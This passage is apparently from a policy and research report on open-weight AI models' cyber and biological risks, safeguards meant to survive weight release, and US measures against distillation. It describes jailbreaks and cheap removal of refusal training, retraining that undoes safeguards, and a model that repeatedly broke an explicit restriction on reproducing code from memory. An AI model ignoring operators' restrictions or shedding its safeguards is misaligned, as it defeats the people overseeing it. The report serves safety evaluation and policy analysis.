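Kimi K3 was close to the best closed models on general tests but far behind them at writing exploits. Distillation from a guarded Claude seems to explain this contrast, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the same explanation. The government testers ran the American models with their outer safeguards off, so they saw abilities that a distiller would not have seen. This explanation assumes that Moonshot distilled Claude on a large scale, which is disputed.

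Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues more broadly in *Import AI 465* that he thinks open-weight models can look very strong and still generalise less well than closed ones. Clark cites the UK institute's finding that the gap was wider on the simulated network than on short tasks, though the institute treats its network results as the weaker evidence. Clark also suspects that Moonshot tuned K3 to do well on popular benchmarks, which would explain uneven results whether or not Moonshot distilled anything.

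GLM 5.1, an earlier Z.ai model supposedly distilled from Opus 4.6, beat Opus 4.6 on a private security test described in *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*. If it was distilled, this shows that a distilled model can outperform its source on at least some tasks. In the test, models try to find and exploit flaws that the test's designers discovered themselves, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. The result is harder to dismiss than a high score on a public benchmark because a laboratory can't easily tune a model for a test it has never seen.

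A student model is probably weak wherever it has little training data, but the developer can fill the gap with its own training, as happened quickly with GLM-5.3. A developer can also leave a gap on purpose, as Moonshot did when it reduced cyber training for Kimi K3.1 Pro. K3's low score on exploits in July therefore applies only to that model at that time, and is a poor reason to expect distilled models in general to be safe.

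### Biological and chemical weapons

A model's ability to help make biological weapons is harder to test than its ability to hack, because evaluators can safely run an exploit on a simulated network but cannot safely try out instructions for a biological weapon. Instead, they ask models about laboratory work and compare the answers with those of experts, which tests knowledge rather than practical skill.

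The biology part of CAISI's July 2026 evaluation of GLM-5.2 measured how readily the model answered sensitive questions, but not how much the answers would help. Mindgard's jailbreaks of two Kimi models and FAR.AI's of DeepSeek V4 Pro are evidence of weak safeguards, but don't establish how dangerous the models' knowledge was.

In mid-2025, OpenAI's study of gpt-oss found that the best open-weight models were close to expert level on some biology tests. Since then, GLM-5.2 has matched a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability, and Kimi K3 is stronger. The 2025 results are therefore best read as a lower limit on what open-weight models can now do in biology. They are even less informative about chemistry, because OpenAI trained its two most dangerous versions of gpt-oss for biology and for cyberattacks.

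The gap of 4 to 7 months in cyber ability may not hold for biology. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that its cyber results don't support conclusions about anything else. K3 and GLM-5.3 came out within a month of each other and differ greatly at writing exploits, so two models of similar general ability could differ just as much in biology. Copying might add to the danger, if Anthropic is right that distillation from a frontier model improves a student model's dangerous biology skills even when the collected answers contain little biology.

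### Misuse so far

The most serious reported case happened in South Korea, where someone broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions within a few days in late September and early October 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee, citing public reports, says the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for AI-driven penetration testing (attacking a network to find its weaknesses) that ran on a DeepSeek model.

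If the reports are right, the attacker did not need the strongest open-weight model. V4-Pro, the DeepSeek model that the UK institute tested in July, was clearly weaker than GLM-5.2 at attacking a whole network. Large banks also have security staff and defensive software that "The Last Ones" lacks. But the breaches don't show how much of the work the model did. A skilled attacker with an ordinary hacking tool might have got into the same banks, only more slowly. The US agencies also accuse DeepSeek of distilling American models, but the reported facts don't show that the attack depended on anything DeepSeek copied.

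Blanco reports Nathan Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published its weights. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that security researchers feared in June that GLM-5.2 would make advanced hacking much cheaper, but that the AI-made exploits threat analysts had seen until then were of poor quality.

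The lack of known attacks is some evidence that GLM-5.3 did not cause immediate havoc, but it is weaker than it sounds. When a criminal uses Claude, Anthropic may notice and publish a report. When a criminal runs GLM-5.3 on a private server, nobody sees the requests, and investigators may never learn which model the attacker used, if any. Suppose they can identify the model in only one attack out of ten. Then even if there had been five serious attacks with GLM-5.3, the chance that none of them would be traced to it is

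$$0.9^5 \approx 59\%$$

Attackers also need time to adopt a new tool, and victims often discover a break-in long after it happened, so a month is too short to tell.

### What defenders gain

Security teams need the same skills that make these models dangerous. A company can use a model to look for flaws in its own software and fix them before anyone attacks. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too. According to eWeek, Z.ai has published a record of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects.

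Open-weight models have advantages for this work. A bank can use one to examine its private code on its own machines without sending the code to an AI company. It can afford to check more code, given what the UK institute paid per task. Open-weight models are also less likely to refuse. Closed models often can't distinguish defenders from attackers, because both ask how malicious code works. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach when American models refused to help. The Decoder reports that OpenAI models acting autonomously attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and that the company fended off the attack partly with open-weight models.

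Anthropic prefers to give defenders a head start. Through its Project Glasswing, organisations it selected used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before any comparable model was public. That is over four times as many as in Z.ai's record. But those organisations benefited first. A small firm or a foreign hospital outside the programme had to wait for somebody else to fix the software it used, or for an open-weight model that could do similar work.

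The head start was also short, as GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Finding a flaw is quicker than fixing it everywhere. Once attackers and defenders have the same model, the outcome depends largely on who uses it first and how fast the owners of vulnerable systems install updates. Well-staffed companies may gain an advantage, but organisations that rarely update their software probably won't, because attackers can now search for their weaknesses more cheaply.

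Defenders who adopt GLM-5.3 also run the risk that it will ignore their restrictions, for example by changing a network it was told only to scan. When Irregular explicitly forbade the model to reproduce code from memory, it repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers. Pogorelec reports that Irregular advises organisations to test how reliably such a model follows restrictions before giving it wider access to their systems.

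## Safeguards designed to survive release

Refusal training fails against someone who has the weights because it leaves the dangerous ability in the model. Researchers have so far tried to address this by building models that could not help with dangerous tasks even if they stopped refusing. Their best results are for biology in small models. Results for hacking in a large model are much weaker, judging by Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October 2026 after reducing the model's training on cyberattacks.

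### Refusing and being unable

A model that retains an ability without showing it can give the same answers as a model that lacks it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) demonstrated this with small language models. The researchers trained one model on equal amounts of English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the first to imitate the second until the two responded almost identically to text in either language, so that the first model, judged only by its output, appeared to have no Korean ability.

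When the researchers trained both models on Korean text, the first learned it much faster than the English-only model, so its weights must have kept some of what it knew. A third model, which started from random weights and learned only by imitating the English-only model, picked up Korean about as slowly as that model did. The researchers found the same pattern in arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the unwanted skills.

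Testers cannot show that a model lacks a dangerous ability just by asking it dangerous questions. They also have to try teaching it the ability and measure how much training that takes.

### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to prevent a model from learning dangerous information is to leave that information out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they first removed text related to biological weapons from the data.

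The filter had two stages. A keyword search let through more than 90% of the documents, using almost no computing. A small classifier, trained on examples labelled by experts, then checked the rest, so a document could mention pathogens and still be kept. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded everything the keyword search had flagged, about 8% of documents in the main stage of training. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

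The researchers used harmless questions as a stand-in for testing the models' knowledge of biological weapons. In the harder version, which did not show the possible answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than guessing. They lost no measurable ability on unrelated subjects. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards.

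Filtering also held up against accidental damage. Circuit breaking, a rival defence, trains a finished model so that dangerous subjects scramble its internal activity. It quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the model further on ordinary encyclopedia articles. The same training did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of biological weapons.

The 10,000 steps of retraining took only about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost $68 at the $2 an hour per processor assumed earlier. Filtering is still a real improvement on refusal training, which *Badllama 3* removed from a slightly larger model for less than $0.50. But the experiment doesn't show how a filtered model would fare against an attacker with a budget of at least a million dollars, like the one in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss.

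The models were also far weaker than current ones. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their unfiltered model reached 50% on the full biology test, on which always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They used stricter subsets of the questions to correct for such shortcuts. A much larger model might still work out some of the filtered material from the biology left in its training data.

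The researchers also tried adding false information about biological weapons to the training data, hoping to make the truth harder to learn. It didn't work, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false documents taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

### Training against simulated tampering

Filtering has to happen before or during the main training, so it can't help a model that already exists. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, instead rehearsed the attack. Their method repeatedly simulates someone retraining the model and adjusts the weights so that the retraining fails. In simplified form, it minimises

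$$L_{\text{useful}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{a}\big[\, L_{\text{safe}}(a(\theta)) \,\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $a(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack $a$. The first term keeps the model useful. The second is large if the model is unsafe after an attack, and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts.

Tamirisa and colleagues applied the method both to knowledge about weapons and to refusals, and described it as the first to survive their tests. Its weakness is that it averages over only the attacks the developer thought to simulate, and a real attacker can choose a different one. O'Brien and colleagues cite two later sets of tests in which the method struggled to resist retraining and left models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. They left it out of their own comparison because it was expensive and hard to run reliably.

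### Unlearning, then distilling

Unlearning methods try to remove an ability from a trained model. Some train the model to predict the unwanted text badly while still predicting everything else well. Others push its probabilities on that text towards random guessing, or disrupt its internal activity. In each case the ability mostly stays in the weights, as Korean did, and a little retraining restores it.

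Lee and colleagues found that distillation can make unlearning harder to reverse. They applied an unlearning method to a model, then used it as the teacher for a student that started with random weights. The student learned the teacher's remaining skills without the unwanted one. It relearned the unwanted skill much more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the material.

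How much protection distillation gave depended on how well the unlearning before it had worked. In the arithmetic experiment, the best unlearning method left the teacher model able to solve 80% of the addition and subtraction problems, which it was supposed to keep solving, and 1.3% of the multiplication and division problems, which it was supposed to forget. With another method, the figures were 62% and 6.8%, and distillation then gave less protection.

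Training a large student from random weights is very expensive. The researchers therefore tried starting from a damaged copy of the teacher:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the teacher's weights to replace. Distillation then repairs the student. A higher $\alpha$ removes the ability more thoroughly, but the repair takes more computing. At the strongest setting, the student was as hard to retrain as a model built from perfectly filtered data and took 60–80% as much computing to produce. The developer had to label only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

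Those results come from models with about 100 million weights. In a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues tried to remove knowledge related to biological weapons and cyberattacks from a Gemma model with 2 billion weights. Relearning became slower, but the model's score on a broad knowledge test fell by 4.88% on average, and some rival methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers think this was because they could distil on only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training used.

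Copying a closed model would not normally remove dangerous abilities in this way. A laboratory that distils Claude will usually start from a base model that has already been trained on much of the web. The student therefore resembles the model that was proficient in Korean and was trained to imitate one that was not. Even if Claude's answers contained nothing dangerous, training on them could leave the student's existing dangerous knowledge in its weights.

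### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that anyone could download it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training. Moonshot traced this to security-related text in a middle stage of training and security tasks in the later reinforcement learning. For the public version, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

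Moonshot compared the result with a version trained without these cuts. Each model had three attempts to turn recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel into working attacks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for two other open-weight models.

| Model | Moonshot's score | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
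|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |

Moonshot has not published the test, but all four scores fit a test with 21 tasks. If that is right, the cuts lowered the model's score by two tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Further training raised the score above K3's by ten tasks even with the cuts, and by twelve without them.

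An attacker could also make up the difference by trying more often. If every task is equally hard and every attempt is independent, a model that solves 81.0% of tasks within three attempts succeeds on 42.5% of single attempts and would solve about 94% of tasks within five. In practice, the released model may be unable to solve some tasks, however many attempts it gets.

*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the company's modest stated aim of avoiding weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot also argued that open models help defenders. By its own figures, the cuts lowered K3.1 Pro's hacking ability from just above that of DeepSeek's model to just below it. But the standard of not extending the frontier, like marginal risk, loosens as other models improve.

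Neither Maier nor the Reuters report mentions a test of whether retraining would restore the missing skill. Retraining might restore it easily. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, so unlike the *Deep Ignorance* models, it was not trained from scratch on filtered data. Any security knowledge K3 gained from its original training data was there before Moonshot made the cuts.

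### The first independent test

The UK AI Security Institute published its own results on 8 December in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It compared K3.1 Pro with the restricted model Anthropic had released in June, using three new simulated company networks with stronger security than its earlier ones. Martin (2026) reports the outcome for each network in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*.

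| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life, a small company | Full attack in 3 of 10 attempts | Full attack in 2 of 10 |
| A harder version of Doing Life | One full attack | None, but came close |
| Zero Energy, the hardest | None | None |

The numbers are too small to rank the two models, but they put K3.1 Pro in a different class from K3. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. As in the institute's earlier tests, the networks had no human defenders. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have completed Zero Energy, so the best closed models are still ahead.

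The institute tested only the version that Moonshot released. The version without the cuts might have done better, and the results don't show whether retraining would restore what Moonshot removed. Even with the cuts, the released model was very good at hacking. It was about as capable as one that only vetted organisations can use, and an attacker would have little need to retrain it first.

### Why hacking is harder to remove than biology

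A biological attack requires much specialised knowledge that appears in only a small share of the documents on the web, but hacking draws heavily on skills that developers want their models to have. A model that can read an unfamiliar program, work out why it crashes and keep trying until a repair passes its tests can do much of the work of writing an exploit. If Moonshot had removed everything that contributes to this ability, its model would have been poor at coding.

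Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* supports this view. The security company found that K3 trailed the best closed models more in carrying out long operations reliably and recovering from setbacks than in basic security knowledge. Moonshot then gave K3.1 Pro far more reinforcement learning in hundreds of fields. Practice at long tasks in any of those fields could have made the model better at hacking, even though Moonshot had removed the security tasks.

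### Supplying what the model lacks

A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract with the question. Circuit breaking prevented this, and a model with both defences resisted more kinds of attack than a model with either one. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied it with documents.

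The model's help is somewhat less valuable when the user supplies the documents. The researchers note that anyone who can find the right paper could read it without a model. This argument is reasonable for simple facts, but weaker when the model can combine many papers or explain why an experiment failed.

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is a harsher test of filtering, because the company had filtered the model's training data, then retrained the model and gave it a web browser. The altered model's biology scores show that it could still help with biology despite the filtering. Without an unfiltered version of the same model, no one can tell how much difference the filtering made.

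### Whether developers will use these methods

These safeguards depend on the developer wanting them to work. Filtering takes little computing power, but a model that knows less virology is less useful to a vaccine company, and one that is bad at finding flaws is less useful to a security team. A closed developer could avoid this loss by filtering its model and then letting trusted customers connect it to a database of the missing material, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. An open-weight developer cannot reserve the database for trusted users once the material is in circulation.

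Outsiders also find it hard to check what a developer has done. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their data, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how they measured the effect. Moonshot's comparison of two versions is more informative, though nobody else can repeat it.

### Distilling the missing ability back in

A company that wanted to restore what another developer had filtered out of a model could train the model on a stronger model's answers. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on scientific text, but worked explanations from a capable teacher model might be more effective. The company could also use far more training data. On the assumptions used earlier for its alleged campaign, MiniMax collected 26 billion tokens from Claude, about 85 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood.

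The company would need a teacher model that answers dangerous questions, and closed models refuse many of them, as Z.ai allegedly found with Fable. An open-weight model with its refusals removed would be an easier teacher to use, but anyone who has such a model can ask it directly. Distilling from it into a filtered model would be worthwhile mainly if the filtered model were better in other ways, such as planning, and lacked only the specialised knowledge.

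One developer's filter gives little protection while a comparable unfiltered model is available. If every leading open-weight developer filtered its training data, an attacker would have to get the missing knowledge from a guarded closed model or assemble it from documents, which would take longer and require more skill.

A company might also restore some of the ability by accident when it distills general reasoning into a filtered model, if Anthropic is right that even answers with little biology in them can make a student model more dangerous in that field. The encyclopedia experiment doesn't rule this out, because articles don't teach reasoning the way a strong model's worked solutions can.

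Filtering training data should protect better against this kind of accident in biology than in hacking. Better reasoning can't easily supply an obscure laboratory detail missing from the training data, but it can help a model find a flaw in code it is given.

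## Proposals to stop unauthorised copying

If other developers could not train on a closed model's answers, a practice called distillation, its abilities would take longer to reach open-weight models. Closed laboratories already use technical defences against distillation, and since April 2026 US officials and legislators have also proposed penalties. By mid-October the government had not imposed any of these penalties for distillation. Its most forceful step so far is a November rule on computer chips, which is not mainly about copying models.

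### What existing law covers

No federal statute deals specifically with distillation, so a company must sue under older law. The most obvious claim is breach of contract. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms forbid customers from training competing models on their models' answers, so a laboratory that opens an account and does so breaks its agreement. But a laboratory that buys Claude's answers from a reseller may never have agreed to the terms, and an American judgment against a company in Beijing is hard to collect. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed claims by the social network X against Bright Data, which collected and sold X users' public posts, partly because X was using its terms to control the copying of text in which it held no copyright. An AI company could run into the same problem.

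Copyright offers closed developers little help. American law protects works by human authors, as an appeals court confirmed in 2025, so there is usually no copyright in a model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic also give customers any rights in the output. Copyright doesn't protect methods either, and a student model mostly learns skills, such as how to check a proof. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, calls the question of who owns the data in AI systems "fraught". American laboratories defend their own training on other people's books and articles as fair use, and a court that accepted this defence might have to accept it from Moonshot too.

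Trade-secret law protects some parts of a model better than others. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A closed model's weights should qualify, and so might the reasoning that Anthropic now encrypts, but answers that any customer can buy probably don't. The Act also permits reverse engineering (studying a product to work out how it functions), and a distiller could claim to have done that. But the Act treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, and an appeals court held in 2020 that using a bot to take millions of insurance quotes from a public website could break trade-secret law, even though anyone could look up a single quote.

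The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers. The Supreme Court interpreted it narrowly in 2021, ruling that a police officer who took money to look up a number plate had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed to use the database, even though he misused it. By the same reasoning, a paying customer who trains a model on Claude's answers probably doesn't violate the Act. Someone who returns under a false name after a ban runs a much greater risk of violating it, and paying with a stolen card is a crime whatever the buyer does with the answers.

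### The April 2026 memorandum

In a memorandum released on 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. According to *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026), the memorandum promised that the government would share information about such campaigns with AI companies, help the companies coordinate their defences, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold the copiers accountable.

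Kratsios also gave a safety reason for acting in the memorandum. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, he wrote that distillation allows foreign actors to "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. But a copied model can lack the original's safeguards even if nobody deliberately removes them. None of the four promises would improve a copied model's safeguards.

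The State Department reportedly told its diplomats the next day to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and it sent a formal protest to Beijing. China's embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander". Uren thinks the memorandum's promises are reasonable but too weak to stop the copying, and compares them with American measures that failed to stop 20 years of intellectual-property theft. Uren mainly criticises the memorandum for leaving out export controls on chips, and suggests the reason may be that President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping a little over three weeks after its release.

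### H.R. 8283

The day before the memorandum came out, the U.S. House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The vote was 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's page on the bill (2026). Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, both Republicans from Michigan, had introduced it a week earlier. The committee amended the text, so some original provisions may have changed.

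The original bill defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The copier must also do at least one of the following:

- get around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- use fraudulent or unauthorised credentials;
- violate terms that specifically forbid training another model on the outputs.

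Officials may infer the copier's purpose from the volume and pattern of queries, coordination between accounts, and whether the querying coincided with another model's development.

Because one condition is enough, a foreign company that used its real name and paid its bills would still count as an attacker if it broke the terms of service by training on the model's answers. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports the objection that terms of service are a poor basis for federal sanctions because they are private contracts that differ between companies and can change often. The suggested remedy is to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction.

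The bill also covers any foreign person who carries out such an attack, not only those in China. It could therefore apply to a French or Canadian company, but not to an American one.

If the bill became law, the State Department would have 180 days to lead an assessment of who has carried out such attacks and who sold the attackers access. It would then publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of those responsible for attacks in the past year. The President could choose to freeze their American property and prohibit transactions with them.

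A committee of officials would also have to vote within 210 days on whether to add attackers to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign companies that face restrictions on American exports. As introduced, the bill requires this vote only for attacks that occur after the assessment is complete. If the assessment took the full 180 days, the vote would cover at most 30 days of attacks. The committee would not have to vote on the campaigns that American companies and agencies have already alleged, although those could still lead to sanctions.

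A company could also appear on the list without a public explanation. The State Department could not publish a closed developer's confidential information without permission, so a developer that made an accusation could keep the proof private. The critics in 何's article want a public summary of the evidence for each accusation.

The assessment could be more useful than the penalties. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which supports the bill, acknowledges that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any particular laboratory's work. Government investigators with access to account records and intelligence might be able to find out. Their report to Congress would have to be unclassified, apart from an optional annex.

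Just Security thought Congress might attach the bill to the annual defence authorisation. In June, CongressDocket's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) listed the April committee vote as the latest action. Hansen (2026) was still urging the federal government to pass the bill on 15 November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

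### Sanctions and the Entity List

According to Fedasiuk, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened on 21 July 2026 to sanction Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". A joint report in November from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China also includes recommendations under the heading "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction".

The administration has been slow to act on its threats. By June, a panel from several agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that no listing over distillation had followed by 15 October. There appear to have been none since.

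Adding a Chinese AI laboratory to the Entity List might not affect it much. Exporters already need a licence to send advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in China. The list restricts what Americans can export to a company but does not prevent them from downloading its models.

Blocking sanctions would go further. Just Security warns that they would affect payments, hosting and licensing, and would raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2 on Kimi.

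Whether sanctions would deter copying depends on how much copying changes a laboratory's chance of being punished. Suppose that copying saves a laboratory an amount $B$, costs it $C$, and raises its chance of a penalty $S$ from $p_0$ to $p_1$. Copying is then worthwhile if

$$B - C > (p_1 - p_0)\,S$$

In an invented example, $B$ is $50 million, $C$ is $2 million and $S$ is $200 million. If copying raises the chance of the penalty from 10% to 50%, the expected penalty rises by $80 million and the laboratory should stop. If the chance rises only from 50% to 60%, the expected penalty rises by $20 million and copying still pays. A Chinese laboratory that expects the US government to sanction it whether or not it copies therefore has little reason to stop.

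Just Security therefore prefers optional sanctions to automatic ones. The President could withhold them if a laboratory stopped using fraudulent accounts and made commitments that outsiders could verify. This might work, but verification would be difficult because a laboratory could keep buying answers through resellers.

China has threatened countermeasures. It restricted exports of rare-earth metals during its 2025 trade dispute with the United States, so it has ways to cause economic harm. The delay in listing DeepSeek suggests that the administration takes this risk seriously.

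### Sharing information between laboratories

Developers of closed models can make copying harder by warning one another. When Anthropic's safeguards frustrated Zhipu's alleged attempt to copy Fable, Zhipu reportedly turned to another American developer's model. That developer could have blocked Zhipu sooner if it had known which accounts and payment details to look for.

Anthropic shares some technical indicators with other laboratories, but Just Security cites an April Bloomberg report that such sharing remained limited because companies were unsure what antitrust law allowed. Competitors that agree on which customers to turn away can look like a cartel. According to Just Security, narrow sharing of security information would probably survive a court challenge, but cautious company lawyers are likely to restrict it anyway.

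There is a precedent for removing this doubt. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of information about cybersecurity threats, and Congress put similar protection into law the next year. The Law Reform Institute, the organisation behind the Just Security article, has asked the two agencies for similar guidance on distillation.

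Another bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would help companies defend against distillation. Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, proposed it in October. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports that it would direct NIST to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that much open research depends on.

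Sharing information about suspicious customers takes little effort compared with sanctions, and it does not require anyone to prove in public which laboratory was behind an account. But if laboratories shared a list of these customers, a start-up that one of them had wrongly flagged could lose access to all the leading models at once.

### The November rule on chips

Chinese companies can't freely import the most advanced American chips, but they have been able to rent them in other countries. On 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted such rentals with an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*.

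Under the rule, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. They also need one to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. The Next Web's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres* (2026) reports that US-based companies are exempt from the second requirement if they file monthly reports.

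According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, and the public can comment until 19 January. The rule also removes an earlier export control on certain model weights, part of a Biden-era regulation that the government never enforced.

The licence requirement applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", either in one data centre or across several that are linked. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 processors, the type on which OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b. Training that model took 2.1 million processor-hours, which would be almost four months on 760 H100s. A leading model in late 2026 would probably need far more, so a laboratory limited to this much rented computing power would struggle to train one from scratch.

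Training on another model's answers takes much less. A common estimate is that training requires six arithmetic operations per token for every weight the model uses on that token. Assume that a student model uses 50 billion weights at a time, and that each processor manages 400 trillion useful operations per second. One pass through 26 billion tokens, the amount MiniMax might have collected from Claude on the assumptions used earlier, would take

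$$\frac{6 \times (5 \times 10^{10}) \times (2.6 \times 10^{10})}{760 \times (4 \times 10^{14})} \approx 26{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

That is about seven hours, or about three days if the estimate is too low by a factor of ten. The rule therefore does little to prevent this step, though it could restrict the much larger computations needed to train a base model and run reinforcement learning at scale.

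The rule's stated aim is to stop companies from countries of concern using American chips to train advanced models, and the department lists weapons development and cyber-espionage among the dangers. The rule's official summary does not mention distillation, but the rule and the efforts against distillation reinforce each other, because a laboratory short of chips has more reason to copy models and needs more chips if it can't. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, supports H.R. 8283 partly because, it says, China gets around chip controls by distilling American models instead of training its own.

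### Punishing fraud or punishing distillation

The economic case for action is that copiers benefit from research that others paid for. Harrigan told Johnson that China could stay 6 to 12 months behind for 5 to 10% of the spending, wait for the American market to falter, and then overtake it. The percentages are Harrigan's own and are based on the assumption that distillation explains most of China's progress, which is far from certain. Just Security adds that the copied abilities could reach the Chinese military, and argues that private defences cannot make copying expensive enough to stop it.

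Whitesides argues on safety grounds that each month's delay "is a month we gain to build the safeguards this technology needs". The argument is good if developers and defenders use the time. A laboratory facing less competition might test its models more carefully, or it might simply keep its lead.

The main objection to restricting distillation itself is that almost every AI developer uses it. Fedasiuk writes that every AI laboratory does, and that a ban would be unenforceable because any lawful customer can turn a model's answers into training data. Fedasiuk also argues that even a working ban would protect two or three leading laboratories at the expense of all the other developers who build on their advances.

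Fedasiuk therefore proposes sanctions for industrial-scale fraud, not for distillation, and thinks the US government already has the legal powers it needs. This approach fits existing law well because investigators can prove that a customer used false identities or stolen cards without establishing what a model learned. The sanctions also would not punish an honest start-up that trains a small model on a few thousand answers.

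However, the proposal is limited as a safety measure. A laboratory could buy Claude's answers openly, train a model on them and publish its weights, and that model would be just as dangerous as one made with fake accounts. A closed developer might also permit such a model.

Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, has called for American laboratories to distil too. H.R. 8283 would not prevent this, because it applies only to foreigners, but the closed companies' terms would still forbid it without permission. More American open-weight models would give customers an alternative to Chinese ones and put pressure on the closed companies' prices. They would also spread capabilities further, and their refusals would be as easy to remove as those of other open-weight models.

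### Early effects on Chinese developers

The best evidence that any of these measures is working comes from anonymous sources familiar with two Chinese companies' plans, quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One source said this was partly because safeguards against distillation were becoming more effective, and that the new chip rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later.

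A week after the rule took effect, Moonshot forecast that the interval between its major releases would grow from six months to a year or more in the extreme case that it lost all its overseas computing power. Data centres in Asia are already approaching potential American clients to replace Chinese demand, which suggests they expect the rule to have an effect.

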